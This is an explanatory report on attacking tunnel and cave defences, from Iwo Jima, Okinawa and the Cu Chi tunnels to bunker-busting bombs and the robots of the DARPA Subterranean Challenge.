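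According to the official history, even minute study of the records does not settle the question. But the two sides were largely talking about different targets. The Marines have the better case on pillboxes and gun positions, and Blandy's report supports them. The ships did most of their useful work on the last day, and Blandy concluded that reducing a strongly defended position takes ample time, ships and ammunition. On the eve of the landing, he also told his superior that another day would let the ships find and destroy more positions, although he thought the landing could succeed without it.

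The Navy's argument is stronger on the tunnels. Months of bombing had already encouraged the garrison to dig, and Blandy accepted that some defences would remain undiscovered until troops were ashore. Another week of close-range fire would probably have saved Marines' lives near the airfields, but they would still have had to fight for the caves.

### Inspecting bombed caves in Afghanistan

American weapons became far more accurate over the next sixty years, but accuracy alone did not enable them to reach deep tunnels. In August 2007 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency sent a team to Tora Bora to examine several caves that the United States had bombed. Tegnelia described the visit in written testimony the following March, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Technologies to Combat Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2008). He wrote that "the defense is prevailing" and that recent field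 assessments had shown less progress against buried targets than his agency had believed.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Facing the Hard Truth* connects that judgement to the Tora Bora inspection. This is plausible, but Tegnelia mentioned the caves in a different part of his statement and did not name the assessments that had changed his mind. He also gave no depths, bomb types or damage measurements. His agency was asking Congress for money to develop better weapons, including a 30,000-pound bomb called the Massive Ordnance Penetrator, so it had a reason to stress the shortcomings of existing ones. The admission still carries some weight because the agency was responsible for solving the problem.

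Demand for bunker-busting weapons has kept growing. Park (2026) writes in *Bunker Busters* that they were once meant for a small set of special targets but have become mainstream because America's adversaries responded to precision bombing by burying more of their activities.

### Stopping a site without destroying it

Because deep sites are so hard to crush, planners often aim for functional defeat instead, which means cutting a site's power, air or communications. The aim is to shut the site down only for a specified period, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Threats Go Deep*. Military Times' *Tunnel warfare will test the Air Force’s ability to spy and bomb* (2019) says that one precision bomb on the right room or air intake may do what a whole squadron would once have attempted.

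The Air Force Research Laboratory once asked companies for ideas on defeating a command post in a tunnel complex at the base of a granite mountain. The complex had two entrances with 60 metres of granite above each, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. An attacker would have to send a shock through all that rock to crush the command post, but could look for its antennas and cables if the aim was only to stop it from communicating.

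Sepp ranks the possible results from least to most severe: disrupting life support, making the interior unfit for people, entombing the site, and annihilating it. The milder results require less explosive but more intelligence, since the attacker has to know which vent or cable serves which room. Backup systems can make a single cut useless, and the effect lasts only until somebody repairs the damage, so the attacker has to strike every week if a crew can restore a vent in that time.

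Functional defeat works better against a headquarters or a missile base than against a network like Gaza's, where there may be no single cable or fan whose loss would stop the fighters.

### Judging the damage from above

After a strike, the attacker has to decide whether it worked, usually from photographs. A crater shows where a bomb landed, but the tunnel beneath it may have collapsed, cracked or survived. A blocked entrance may have an intact tunnel behind it and another way out that nobody has found. At Iwo Jima, poor photographs kept the Americans from accurately assessing even the guns and pillboxes on the surface.

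The 2026 war with Iran produced a much larger disagreement over what had survived. President Donald Trump said that perhaps 18 or 19 percent of Iran's missile capability remained. A confidential CIA assessment reported by the Washington Post estimated that about 70 percent of the missiles and 75 percent of the mobile launchers had survived, according to *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, an essay by the pseudonymous military history writer Secretary of Defense Rock (2026). The CIA also found that Iran had reopened nearly all of its underground missile stores, so damage to the entrances had been a poor guide to what survived inside.

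Satellite photographs are better at showing that people have returned to a site than at showing damage underground. *Construction Of Iran's "Eagle 44" Underground Airbase Hasn't Stopped Despite War* (Ellis-Jones, October 2026) reported images of new construction and cleared wreckage at a base with underground hangars. The images are good evidence that Iran still wants to use the base, but they cannot show how many hangars are intact.

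### What bombing does achieve

Bombardment is very effective against anything defenders leave on the surface. Lieutenant General Tadamichi Kuribayashi, the Japanese commander on Iwo Jima, reported to his superiors that three days of bombardment had left his beach positions nearly unusable, although his men had spent many days and a great deal of material building them. He concluded that American ships and aircraft could force a landing on any beach they chose, and that trying to prevent one would only bring heavy losses. Shelling also stripped away camouflage, exposing positions that the attackers could then hit directly.

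Bombardment also keeps defenders below ground while it lasts, so they cannot easily man their guns, watch for an attack or bring up supplies. The first waves of Marines, who landed just behind an intense bombardment, met only slight opposition. Later that day, heavy artillery and mortar fire struck the beaches, much of it from positions the Americans could not locate. The bombardment had suppressed these guns without destroying them, so it helped only troops who could take advantage of the pause.

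Lieutenant General Holland Smith, who commanded the expeditionary troops, considered the bombardment and continued fire support indispensable to capturing the island. But he reported that infantry still had to overcome many of the fortifications with their own weapons, flamethrowers and explosives.

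## Clearing caves one by one on Iwo Jima and Okinawa

The infantry who landed on Iwo Jima faced a defence that Kuribayashi had designed to wear them down. He had seen earlier Japanese garrisons lose their islands by fighting at the water's edge or charging in the open, and he expected little help from Japan's depleted fleet and air force. According to Alexander's *Closing In*, a Marine Corps account of the battle, Kuribayashi gave up the beach for a long fight from prepared positions inland, hoping the Americans might lose heart. The Japanese navy still insisted on building blockhouses behind the beaches, and the American bombardment wrecked them.

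Half the garrison put down their weapons to dig tunnels. Miles of them linked the main positions, and every cave had several exits and air vents. One installation inside Mount Suribachi, the volcano at the island's southern end, was seven storeys deep. Kuribayashi told his men to stay where they were and kill ten Americans for every Japanese who died. He kept no mobile reserve and planned no retreat from one line to the next, so the Marines had to take each position separately.

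The digging also hid how many men he had. Iwo Jima's only fresh water is rain, and American intelligence officers calculated from the cisterns and rainfall that at most 13,000 men could live there. The garrison was about twice that size and had lived on half rations of water for months.

### The deeper defence around Shuri

On Okinawa, Lieutenant General Mitsuru Ushijima commanded more than 100,000 men, about 20,000 of them local recruits who mostly worked as labourers and carriers. His staff assumed they could not win. According to *Where is the Enemy?*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history *Okinawa: The Last Battle*, they aimed to deny the Americans the island as long as possible and inflict as many casualties as they could. Ushijima left the landing beaches and two nearby airfields almost undefended and concentrated his army in the southern third of the island, in rings of fortified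 hills around the town of Shuri. The Americans spent eight days ashore before they ran into his main line.

*Japan's Battle of Okinawa, April-June 1945* (Huber, 1990), which draws on Japanese military archives, counts 60 miles (97 kilometres) of tunnels on Okinawa, enough to shelter the whole army. *The Final Campaign* gives the headquarters tunnel under Shuri as 1,287 feet (392 metres) long and up to 160 feet (49 metres) deep. A typical machine-gun cave was much smaller. Its crew entered from the back of a hill and crawled along a passage four and a half feet high to a firing slit that might be only eight inches wide. The slit usually faced the far side of the next ridge, so American troops came under fire just after they crossed the crest, where their own guns could help them least.

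The Americans learned to exploit the poor connections between caves. Each company or battalion dug its own, and few tunnels or covered trenches linked one battalion's caves to another's. Large forces moving between them in daylight were exposed to American guns and aircraft. Huber concluded that men under attack had to defend their position to the death, because their neighbours could not reach them and they could not withdraw.

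### How troops attacked a cave

*Tactics and Tactical Decisions*, another chapter of the Army history, describes the method that American troops worked out at Shuri. Artillery first fired at the cave openings. This killed few of the men deep inside, to whom even battleship shells sounded like ping-pong balls, but it drove the gunners back from their slits and further inside, where they could cover less of the ground in front.

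Tanks and infantry then crept forward over the ground the gunners could no longer hit. The tanks fired into the cave opening at point-blank range while riflemen watched for Japanese soldiers rushing the tanks with explosives. On Iwo Jima, an armoured bulldozer often had to cut a road before any tank could get close.

The Americans used fire next. On Okinawa, the flame tanks carried 300 gallons (1,100 litres) of petrol thickened with napalm and shot it through a tube fitted inside the gun barrel. One flame tank on Iwo Jima could reach about 125 yards (114 metres). The flame killed men near the mouth of a cave or drove them out into machine-gun fire. In places too rough for tanks, soldiers carried flamethrowers on their backs, which was extremely dangerous. In the last days on Iwo Jima, Japanese fire hit one man's equipment and he burned to death.

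Once the infantry had a foothold on the hill, they worked down to the cave openings from above, out of line of the firing slits. A demolition team then collapsed the mouth with explosives. Engineers sometimes pumped as much as 100 gallons of petrol into a cave through a hose and lit it with a tracer bullet or a phosphorus grenade. The explosion burned the interior and could close several openings at once. Lieutenant General Simon Buckner, the American commander on Okinawa, called this "blowtorch and corkscrew", meaning flame and explosives.

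As soon as the shelling stopped, the Japanese sent men to the surface to attack the few Americans who had got through before they could dig in. Units new to this fighting suffered most. By Huber's count, the 1st Marine Division averaged 1,559 battle casualties a week in its first two weeks of full combat on Okinawa and 679 a week afterwards. He attributes such falls to units learning the method, although the defenders were also weakening. He thinks infantry alone might have reached a stalemate and that tanks made an advance possible.

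The strongest positions took far more work. Kuribayashi's concrete headquarters on Iwo Jima withstood tank shells and 40-pound shaped charges (explosives formed to concentrate their blast). The Marines spent two days destroying the positions around it, then used bulldozers to seal an entrance and several air vents, and wrecked the building with four tons of explosives. Kuribayashi had already moved to a nearby cave.

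### Why cleared caves came back to life

Closing one cave entrance did not clear a complex that had others. *Final Operations on Iwo Jima*, from the Marine Corps' official history, describes a ridge near the east coast that the Marines had to fight for repeatedly. They first took it on 7 March with flamethrowers and explosives and moved on. Several days later, a machine gunner inside the ridge killed a Marine carrying ammunition, and other hidden gunners then shot at stretcher bearers.

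The Marines who went back found that the entrances covered one another and that the tunnels behind them connected. Defenders would fire from one hole and reappear at another, 20 yards away and higher up. To attack one hole, the Marines had to guard all the others they could see. The tunnels also curved, so defenders could escape bullets and grenades by running further in. Flamethrowers eventually forced 40 men to surrender, many of them Koreans.

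Within hours, more Japanese troops came through the tunnels and reoccupied the ridge. That night the Japanese blew up part of it with mines and aircraft bombs, burying some of the Marines camped there up to their necks in ash. By dawn the Marines had only one serious casualty, but they had fought for the same ground three times, having thought they had taken it the first time.

Troops advancing through the nearby stronghold that the Marines called Cushman's Pocket knew of only 20 or 30 of its roughly 150 positions. When a bomb fell into a cave mouth elsewhere in the north, smoke came out of connected caves 200 to 300 yards away.

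American officers on Okinawa believed that the Japanese used tunnels to move troops behind them. Huber argues that most of the Japanese found behind American lines had been trapped there when the Americans advanced past them. He is probably right about Okinawa, where the caves of different battalions were poorly connected, but on Iwo Jima Japanese troops did return to the ridge through tunnels. Either way, the attackers had armed men behind them and needed troops to watch ground they had already crossed.

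### Holding times and losses

The American command declared Iwo Jima secure on 16 March, 25 days after the landing. Kuribayashi still had about 500 men in a rocky gorge 700 yards long, and the Marines needed until 25 March to take it. Early the next morning, 200 to 300 Japanese silently attacked American camps near the western beaches and fought for more than three hours. The holding time, counted from the landing to that attack, is 35 days.

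Organized resistance on Okinawa lasted from the landing on 1 April until 21 or 22 June. The Japanese barely contested the first week, so their main defences held for about 74 days.

| | Iwo Jima | Okinawa |
|---|---|---|
| Holding time from the landing | 35 days | 81 or 82 days |
| Defenders | more than 20,000 | more than 100,000 |
| American landing force | more than 80,000 | about 170,000 |
| Casualties in the landing force | 25,851 (Marines only) | 39,420 |
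| Prisoners by the end of organized resistance | 216 | about 7,400 |

On Okinawa, Buckner's Tenth Army had 7,374 killed, 239 missing and 31,807 wounded, according to the Army history, as quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute. For all American forces in the campaign, the U.S. Army's *Okinawa* gives 12,520 killed or missing and 36,631 wounded, plus about 26,000 non-battle casualties. Cartwright's *Battle of Okinawa* puts the Japanese dead at around 100,000 combatants, which can only be approximate because the garrison was not much larger than that. On Iwo Jima, nearly the whole Japanese garrison died.

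The attackers lost about one man killed or wounded for every defender on Iwo Jima, and about four for every ten defenders on Okinawa. *Special Technical Intelligence Bulletin 10*, a wartime American study of cave defences, found that the attackers' losses per Japanese killed were far higher in both battles than in earlier Pacific campaigns.

### Surrenders and stragglers

Very few defenders surrendered while their units could still fight. During the first 70 days on Okinawa, the Americans took fewer than four prisoners a day. The number rose to more than 50 a day in mid-June, then to 343 on 19 June and 977 on 20 June, according to *The Battle Ends*, the Army history's account of the final weeks. By then Ushijima's army had lost its last defensible hills and was short of weapons and medicine. American aircraft had been dropping surrender leaflets since March, so the leaflets alone cannot explain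 the rise.

Prisoners who went back for their comrades were especially persuasive. Two of them, whom the Americans called "Murrymoto" and "Goto", brought in several hundred men. But when one American division stopped firing for an hour on 17 June to broadcast surrender appeals, the Japanese shot holes in a loudspeaker. Fear also kept men underground. Japanese officers told their troops that the Americans would kill them, and on Iwo Jima a soldier caught with a surrender leaflet could expect his own side to execute him.

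On the evening of 21 June, between 15,000 and 18,000 Japanese troops were still scattered among the caves, cliffs and ruins of southern Okinawa. Some were waiting for a chance to surrender, while others tried to slip north in groups of two to five, often in civilian clothes. One American division killed 502 of them in a single night.

In April and May, after the battle for Iwo Jima had officially ended, the U.S. Army's 147th Infantry Regiment killed 1,602 Japanese on the island and captured 867. Roughly a tenth of the garrison had therefore survived the battle, and the Americans took four times as many prisoners in those two months as they had during the fighting before. In April about 200 Japanese attacked a command post and blew up 6,000 cases of dynamite. That month soldiers also found a Japanese field hospital 100 feet (30 metres) underground. After a long discussion with an American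 language officer, its senior doctor called a vote, and the occupants voted 69 to 3 to surrender.

### Why the method worked

The most important reason was that neither garrison could receive help. In early March Kuribayashi radioed Tokyo, "Send me air and naval support and I will hold the island." Tokyo broadcast a song composed for the garrison and sent promotions, but no supplies or reinforcements. The Marine Corps history's *Summary* concludes that a landing like the one on Iwo Jima will succeed if air and naval forces can isolate the island and bombard it first. On Okinawa the Japanese had hoped to isolate the American troops ashore by destroying their fleet with suicide aircraft. The aircraft damaged hundreds of ships but did not cut off the Americans' supplies.

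The Americans also stayed on the ground they took. When Japanese soldiers reoccupied a ridge, the Americans had to fight for it again, but the defenders could not bring in new weapons or recruits, and they had fewer caves left each time the Americans closed one. Both battlefields were small enough for the Americans to finish the job. Even Ushijima's defences on Okinawa lay in an area about 16 miles long and no more than 12 miles wide.

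American commanders kept attacking despite losses that nearly ruined their units. The 5th Marine Division had 8,162 casualties in its first 25 days on Iwo Jima and rated its combat efficiency at 30 percent. An average battalion that had landed with 36 officers and 885 men had about 16 officers and 300 of those men left. Replacements filled some of the gaps, but one battalion reported that they "lacked entirely the will to close with the enemy". By then, tanks were doing much of the work that infantry had done in February.

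### Whether the Americans could have left the garrisons to starve

The Americans had bypassed many strong Japanese garrisons in the Pacific. The foreword to Bartley's *Iwo Jima* (1954), a Marine Corps study, argues that neutralizing the garrison on Iwo Jima would not have been enough, because the United States needed the island as a base. It lay on the direct route from the American bomber fields in the Mariana Islands to Tokyo. Its radar gave Japan two hours' warning of raids, and its runways could save damaged bombers on the way home. The first damaged bomber landed there on 4 March, during the battle.

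A narrower proposal, to secure the airfields and then guard the last pockets instead of storming them, is more persuasive. Between 11 and 26 March, when the Japanese held little besides these pockets, the Marines suffered 3,885 casualties. The 4th Marine Division took 833 of those casualties in six days, attacking a pocket that a prisoner said held about 300 men. At Cushman's Pocket the Marines had no solid line on the west or southwest, yet the men trapped inside neither tried to break out nor mounted a major attack. On 19 March the commander there had two days' food left, and on 21 March Kuribayashi's headquarters radioed that its men had not eaten or drunk for five days.

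But hunger did not make these men surrender. The commander at Cushman's Pocket ordered a final charge, although only 60 of his roughly 450 men were fit to join it. The attack on the camps on 26 March killed at least 53 Americans and wounded 119. If the Marines had stopped earlier, larger groups could have made similar raids on airfields a mile or two away. Containment would probably have saved lives in the last two weeks, but preventing all of those 3,885 casualties would have reduced the Marines' total by only 15 percent.

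A siege would have had drawbacks even on Okinawa, where the Americans had two airfields and most of the island within weeks. From his position in the south, Ushijima could deny them the port of Naha and shell those airfields. A long siege would also have kept the fleet within reach of suicide aircraft, which suited the Japanese plan. Buckner considered landing a division on the southeast coast to go around the Shuri defences, and rejected the idea because his staff could supply the division with food but not ammunition. He feared "another Anzio, but worse", a reference to the 1944 landing in Italy where German forces penned in the Allies for months.

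In November 1944 Ushijima's operations officer, Colonel Hiromichi Yahara, listed the mountains of northern Okinawa among four possible places to make a stand. They were easy to defend but had no strategic value, so the Americans would have had no reason to attack them.

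## Why the Cu Chi tunnels outlasted the raids against them

The Americans could not ignore the Viet Cong's tunnels at Cu Chi, which lay about 40 kilometres from Saigon, the South Vietnamese capital, and across land and river supply routes from Cambodia. The tunnels were also near the Iron Triangle, about 100 square kilometres of jungle where the Viet Cong kept headquarters and stores. American troops raided the area in strength in 1966 and 1967, but the Viet Cong still used the tunnels as a base for attacking Saigon in the Tet Offensive in early 1968.

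No central authority planned the network. Guerrillas fighting the Japanese and then the French dug the first hiding places, and the Viet Cong extended them as the bombing grew worse. Estimates of its total length range from 200 kilometres in Almodovar and Rogers's engineering lecture *The Tunnels of Cu Chi* to 400 kilometres in the Australian government history *Clearing Vietcong tunnels during the Vietnam War* (Anzac Portal).

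### Clay that set like concrete

The tunnels needed no lining. Olson and Morton (2017), in *Why Were the Soil Tunnels of Cu Chi and Iron Triangle in Vietnam So Resilient?*, explain that iron had washed out of the top metre and a half of soil and collected further down, where it bound the clay together like cement. The Viet Cong dug during the monsoon, when the ground was soft. The walls then dried nearly as hard as concrete and resisted softening when the rains returned. Olson, a soil scientist who later crawled through the tunnels, told Asia Times that the walls felt smooth and hardened (*US Army veteran studies Vietnam War tunnels*, 2020).

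The diggers needed little timber or cement, so searchers had few building materials to look for. In Gaza, by contrast, concrete panels can reveal an entrance. The Cu Chi diggers also hid the earth they removed by spreading it under houses, shaping it into furrows for potatoes or tipping it into streams.

According to Almodovar and Rogers, each person normally dug about a cubic metre a day. At that rate, a crew of five digging a passage 1 metre wide and 1.2 metres high could advance about 4 metres a day and replace a collapsed 20-metre stretch in five days.

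### Trapdoors and water bends

The zigzag passages were 0.8 to 1.2 metres wide and sometimes only 0.8 metres high, with at least 1.5 metres of earth overhead. Some complexes had four levels connected by hidden trapdoors. A soldier who had searched the top level might not realize there was another beneath it.

The passage dipped about every 100 metres, and water filled the low point, like the bend in the pipe under a sink. A person could duck through the water but gas could not pass, and the dips also helped control flooding. Air holes slanted up to the surface to keep out the monsoon rain.

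The surface trapdoors had bevelled edges, so that a vehicle could drive over one without breaking it. Sponge rubber and wax made the lid feel like ordinary ground underfoot. The Viet Cong covered it with dead leaves, which they changed every three days. They hid some entrances in pigpens because they expected American soldiers not to search there thoroughly. They placed the entrances in triangles, 40 to 50 metres apart, so that fighters at one could protect the others or escape through them.

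### Operation Crimp

In Operation Crimp, from 8 to 14 January 1966, 8,000 American and Australian troops searched the Ho Bo Woods, north of Cu Chi, for a Viet Cong regional headquarters. They found deserted fortifications, but snipers kept hitting them. The Australians, who formed a blocking line on the northern edge, had covered their whole area by the third day and began to find the tunnels.

Over the next four days the allied troops uncovered nearly 2 kilometres of tunnels, bunkers and chambers, according to Anzac Portal. That is about 1 percent of the lowest estimate of the network's eventual length. At that pace, uncovering 200 kilometres would have taken more than a year.

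The operation was more successful at gathering intelligence than at destroying the tunnels. Stewart (2024), in *Operation CRIMP Nets Trove of Documents (14 JAN 1966)*, describes the damage as partial and reports that an American interrogator estimated that 1.5 million documents were captured, from all the main staff sections of the regional headquarters. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation CRIMP Begins* credits the Australians with only about 7,500 documents and maps, so the figures may count different things. The South Vietnamese armed forces then took sole custody of the papers and failed to use them in time. Stewart, a U.S. Army historian, suggests that better use of them might have helped end the war early, which seems optimistic.

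### Operation Cedar Falls

A year later the Americans returned to look for the same headquarters. In Operation Cedar Falls, from 8 to 26 January 1967, about 30,000 troops tried to seal off the Iron Triangle and destroy everything inside. They removed the villagers of Ben Suc, and engineers bulldozed the jungle to expose entrances. Armoured vehicles dragged trees to leave strips of fine dust, which soldiers checked for footprints in the morning.

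The 25th Infantry Division guarded the Saigon River and searched the woods and plantations beside it. Its results appear in the U.S. Army's *Combat Operations After Action Report* (1967).

| 25th Infantry Division, 8 to 26 January 1967 | |
|---|---|
| Tunnels destroyed | 521 |
| Other Viet Cong structures destroyed | 340 |
| Rice captured or destroyed | 354 tons |
| Viet Cong killed, by body count | 331 |
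| Viet Cong prisoners | 39 |
| American dead | 40 |
| American wounded | 156 |

The report gives no total length for the 521 tunnels, and many were probably small shelters, so they may not have been a large part of the network. The report's daily entries mention only a few tunnels but at least 136 "underground fortifications", which have no separate line in the final list. One company destroyed 61 of these in a single day, which would have been impossible if they had been long passages.

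The largest tunnel complex in the division's account had a 600-metre main passage and ten branches. Soldiers found it on 21 January, removed 60 pounds (27 kilograms) of documents and destroyed the complex. Almodovar and Rogers say the wider operation found the Saigon area's military headquarters and half a million documents, but never found the regional headquarters.

The division's artillery fired 14,644 high-explosive shells and, according to the report, destroyed six bunkers. Most of its fire missions were for harassment and interdiction, which means shelling places the enemy might use.

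Few Viet Cong stayed to fight. One battalion fought hard on the first day and withdrew after dark, and after that the division met mostly small groups. The 173rd Airborne Brigade, on its second visit to the Iron Triangle, had a similar experience. Its account in the U.S. Army's *Combat After Action Report* (1968) describes one sector where the enemy often appeared in twos and threes, and few exchanges of fire lasted more than five minutes. Many of these men were trying to slip in or out of the Triangle along canals and through rice fields. Some died in ambushes, but the rest survived by avoiding the battle the Americans wanted.

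### The tunnel rats

At first, American officers sent ordinary infantrymen into the tunnels. After many were hurt or killed, the Army set up a programme at its Cu Chi base to train volunteers, who became known as tunnel rats. They went in with only a torch and a pistol because a rifle was hard to turn in such a small space. The National Museum of the United States Army's *Tunnel Rats of the Vietnam War* notes that few soldiers could fit into the tunnels.

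A tunnel rat had to look for trapdoors and booby traps while listening for anyone waiting in the dark. The allies' numbers on the surface did not help him much, because two defenders who knew the layout could delay a whole force. If he got through, he searched the rooms for papers and weapons, then set explosives to destroy the tunnel.

The explosives often failed. Both operations took place in the dry season, when the clay was hardest, and only 0.2 inches (5 millimetres) of rain fell on the 25th Division's area during Cedar Falls. Dry clay could withstand grenades and even charges made for blowing craters in roads. When a charge did work, it usually damaged only the top level, and the Viet Cong dug that out again after the troops left. Waiting for the monsoon might not have helped much, because the old walls stayed hard and the wet season was the best time to dig new tunnels.

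Tear gas made a tunnel unusable for about a week before it dispersed, and flooding did little lasting damage. These methods could have given time to troops who meant to stay, but the raiding forces soon left.

### Why the Viet Cong could return

American troops did clear the tunnels in a small area that they never left, the 25th Division's main camp at Cu Chi. The division had built the camp on top of tunnels it had not found, and Viet Cong fighters attacked from inside the perimeter. According to Almodovar and Rogers, the attacks continued until the division had cleared every tunnel within the camp.

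Doing the same across the whole district would have taken a very large force. If the 200 kilometres of tunnel had an entrance every 50 metres, there would have been 4,000 of them. Posting ten men at each would have taken 40,000 soldiers, more than took part in the whole of Cedar Falls, and searchers would first have had to find every entrance. In Cedar Falls the Americans had at most 750 men for each square mile of the Iron Triangle, compared with the roughly 10,000 per square mile they landed on Iwo Jima, and they stayed less than three weeks.

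The Viet Cong also had help from the people living around them. The 25th Division found the population extremely hostile near Phu Hoa Dong, a village that had been a Viet Cong stronghold for many years. Many of the local people who worked at the division's base reported what they saw to the Viet Cong, who then had hours or days to prepare for an attack or withdraw westward until it was over.

The American Battle Monuments Commission describes how surviving communist units and headquarters slipped west into Cambodia during Junction City, the large operation that followed Cedar Falls. From there they could choose when to fight again.

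Supplies were a weakness while the Americans were present. Dang Xuan Teo, a Viet Cong captain, recalled in WGBH's *Interview with Dang Xuan Teo* that troops camped so thickly along the river during Cedar Falls that some fighters could not get through and lived on banana roots and leaves. The rice that the 25th Division took or destroyed would have fed about 1,250 people 700 grams a day each for a year. A cordon lasting months might have starved many fighters out of the area, but this one ended after 19 days, and the routes to the villages and the border reopened.

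By late April 1967 the U.S. Army had sent the 1st Infantry Division back to the jungle northwest of the Iron Triangle to follow up on intelligence gathered since Operation Cedar Falls.

### The B-52 raids of 1969

Bombing eventually did far more damage than the raids had. In 1969 American B-52s carpet-bombed Cu Chi and the Iron Triangle. This is strong evidence that bombing can defeat a tunnel network, but accounts differ on how much the bombers destroyed. Anzac Portal says the bombing left the tunnels uninhabitable. Almodovar and Rogers say it destroyed them for good, but also that the Iron Triangle's network remained in operation throughout the war. Olson and Morton say it destroyed many of the tunnels.

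Olson and Morton's version best fits the physical evidence, since visitors still crawl through surviving stretches. The upper passages, with as little as 1.5 metres of earth above them, were easy to collapse. Lower levels had more protection, and late in the war the Viet Cong built A-shaped shelters that withstood blasts better. But even passages that survived could become unbearable to live in. Olson told Asia Times that the tunnels acted as echo chambers during the bombing and that Vietnamese soldiers lost their hearing.

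Five B-52 strikes around the time of Operation Cedar Falls had also failed to put the network out of use. By 1969 the Americans had moved many of the inhabitants out, stripped away the vegetation and declared the Iron Triangle a free strike zone, where commanders could bomb with few restrictions. An attacker who had to spare people living above the tunnels could not have bombed this way.

The raids also came too late to prevent the attacks on Saigon. The Viet Cong lost so many people in the Tet Offensive that the North Vietnamese army took over more and more of the fighting, and the tunnels became less important.

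### What happened to the defenders

The tunnels protected the Viet Cong's hold on Cu Chi much better than they protected individual fighters. Of the 300 fighters defending the tunnels when Operation Crimp began, only four survived the war, according to Anzac Portal. Anzac Portal also cites Vietnamese estimates that some 12,000 Viet Cong and civilians died in Cu Chi.

The figure of four survivors covers more than nine years of war, and the site does not list where or how the others died, so the figure does not show that the raids worked. Some fighters from the area died in attacks elsewhere. Teo led a squad of thirteen that seized Saigon's radio station during the Tet Offensive. By his account, the squad's last eight men ran short of ammunition and blew up the building with themselves inside.

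Most of Cu Chi's original defenders died, but others took their places. On Iwo Jima, resistance ended because nearly the whole garrison died and nobody could replace it. Teo said Cu Chi's local force grew from a company to a battalion by the end of 1967, the year of Cedar Falls. He had reason to exaggerate, and his claims about American losses are hard to believe, but the attacks launched from Cu Chi a few weeks later make some growth plausible.

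## Sending robots, drones and dogs underground

At Cu Chi, American tunnel rats had to crawl into a tunnel to find out what was in it. Armies can now send in a camera, robot or dog first. Dogs cope fairly well below ground, but robots and drones lose the satellite positioning, daylight and radio they rely on at the surface.

### What stops a machine below ground

Satellite signals don't reach into tunnels, so a robot has to work out its position by adding up its own movements, and small errors accumulate. If its estimate of its heading is wrong by one degree, its calculated position will be almost 9 metres off after a straight 500 metres, which could put it in the wrong tunnel on a map.

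Robots correct these errors by comparing new camera images or lidar scans, which measure distances with laser pulses, with earlier ones. This is difficult in tunnels because they have few landmarks. *SubTGraph* (2026), which describes a way to generate simulated underground sites for testing robots, lists long parallel tunnels that look alike as one of the remaining problems. In a smooth corridor, each laser scan matches the last one, so the robot can't measure how far it has moved. Cameras see only as far as the robot's lamps reach, and dust or smoke can interfere with both cameras and lidar.

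Radio waves fade quickly in earth and rock. They can travel down a straight tunnel by reflecting off the walls, but at a sharp bend most of their energy goes into the wall ahead. These losses multiply, so if each bend lets through 1 percent of the signal, three bends let through one part in a million. Live video usually fails before short text messages do because it needs a stronger signal.

Rubble and stairs stop many wheeled robots. Legged robots can climb them but sometimes fall. Drones can fly over them but can't open doors, and their batteries run down quickly. *An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone weighing about 3.5 kilograms that could fly for up to eight minutes with all its equipment. If it had to return, it could spend only four minutes flying outward, which at 1 metre per second would take it 240 metres from the entrance.

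### Cables, relays and autonomy

A cable or optical fibre is the most dependable way to stay in contact with a robot, and it carries video around any number of bends. But it can snag on rubble or break, a closing door can cut it, and the robot can go no farther than the cable reaches.

Robots can also drop small relay radios as they go, each passing messages to the next. The relays add weight, somebody has to decide where to leave them, and one failed relay may cut off everything farther in.

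An autonomous robot builds its own map, chooses its own route and comes back to report. It can work without a radio link, but the people outside learn nothing until it returns. It also spends about half its time on the way back, and if it falls or gets stuck, they may lose everything it found.

### The DARPA Subterranean Challenge

From 2018 to 2021 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops technology for the U.S. military, ran a competition to improve all of these methods. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) puts its cost at $82 million. Teams competed in tunnels in August 2019 and in multi-storey underground buildings in February 2020. The pandemic forced DARPA to hold the cave round in simulation only. The final, in September 2021, combined all three settings in a course about 900 metres long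 inside a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky.

Each team had an hour to find 40 objects, including mannequins, mobile phones, backpacks and pockets of gas. It scored a point for each object it identified and located to within 5 metres, and it could submit only 45 reports. One person per team supervised all its robots from outside. The organizers added smoke machines, falling debris and hidden doors that closed after a robot had passed.

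DARPA (2021) published the final scores for the teams that used physical robots:

| Team | Points out of 40 | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS | 23 | $2 million |
| CSIRO Data61 | 23 | $1 million |
| MARBLE | 18 | $500,000 |
| Explorer | 17 | none |
| CoSTAR | 13 | none |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 7 | none |
| Coordinated Robotics | 2 | none |
| Robotika | 2 | none |

CERBERUS, a group of mostly European and American universities, won the tie because it had scored its last point earlier, by less than a minute or so. It relied on four-legged robots, each about the size of a large dog, and sent in four. The supervisor used the first robots' maps to give each robot its own area. He also steered a cabled rover to the point where the tunnel, urban and cave sections met, and parked it there so that its antenna could extend the radio network.

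The supervisor let the robots leave radio range, but they could explore for only 5 to 13 minutes before turning back. Tranzatto and colleagues believe these short trips worked better than long ones because he could check the results and redirect the robots. The four robots walked a total of 1,738 metres without falling. They combined lidar, cameras and motion sensors so that if one was unreliable, they could use another. Their average position errors ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 metres, within the 5-metre limit. Finding their way was therefore a smaller problem for the winners than getting stuck or losing contact.

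### Why the robots failed

One CERBERUS robot spent the rest of the final trapped behind an obstacle that had blocked its route. It kept trying to retrace its steps, and only the supervisor could cancel that command. The robot was out of radio range, so he didn't know it was still working. A second robot had the same problem within range, and he freed it with a new command.

Robots on other teams often fell. CSIRO Data61, an Australian team, lost a legged robot on the same railway tracks in both practice runs. By the last minutes of the final, only one of its four ground robots could still move. Both legged robots had fallen, and a tracked robot had come off its treads while crossing a rail, blocking a passage that another robot needed.

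When a robot falls, the data it hasn't sent can be lost. In one of CoSTAR's practice runs, a legged robot lost contact after ten minutes and fell 80 seconds later with 22 unsent reports. Another robot walked close enough to collect the data, but only ten of the reports reached the base. In the same run, a wheeled robot got stuck after 180 metres and a drone after 60 metres. Agha and colleagues blame CoSTAR's low score in the final mainly on hardware faults in the robots' locomotion systems, and say pandemic restrictions had left too little time to integrate the equipment.

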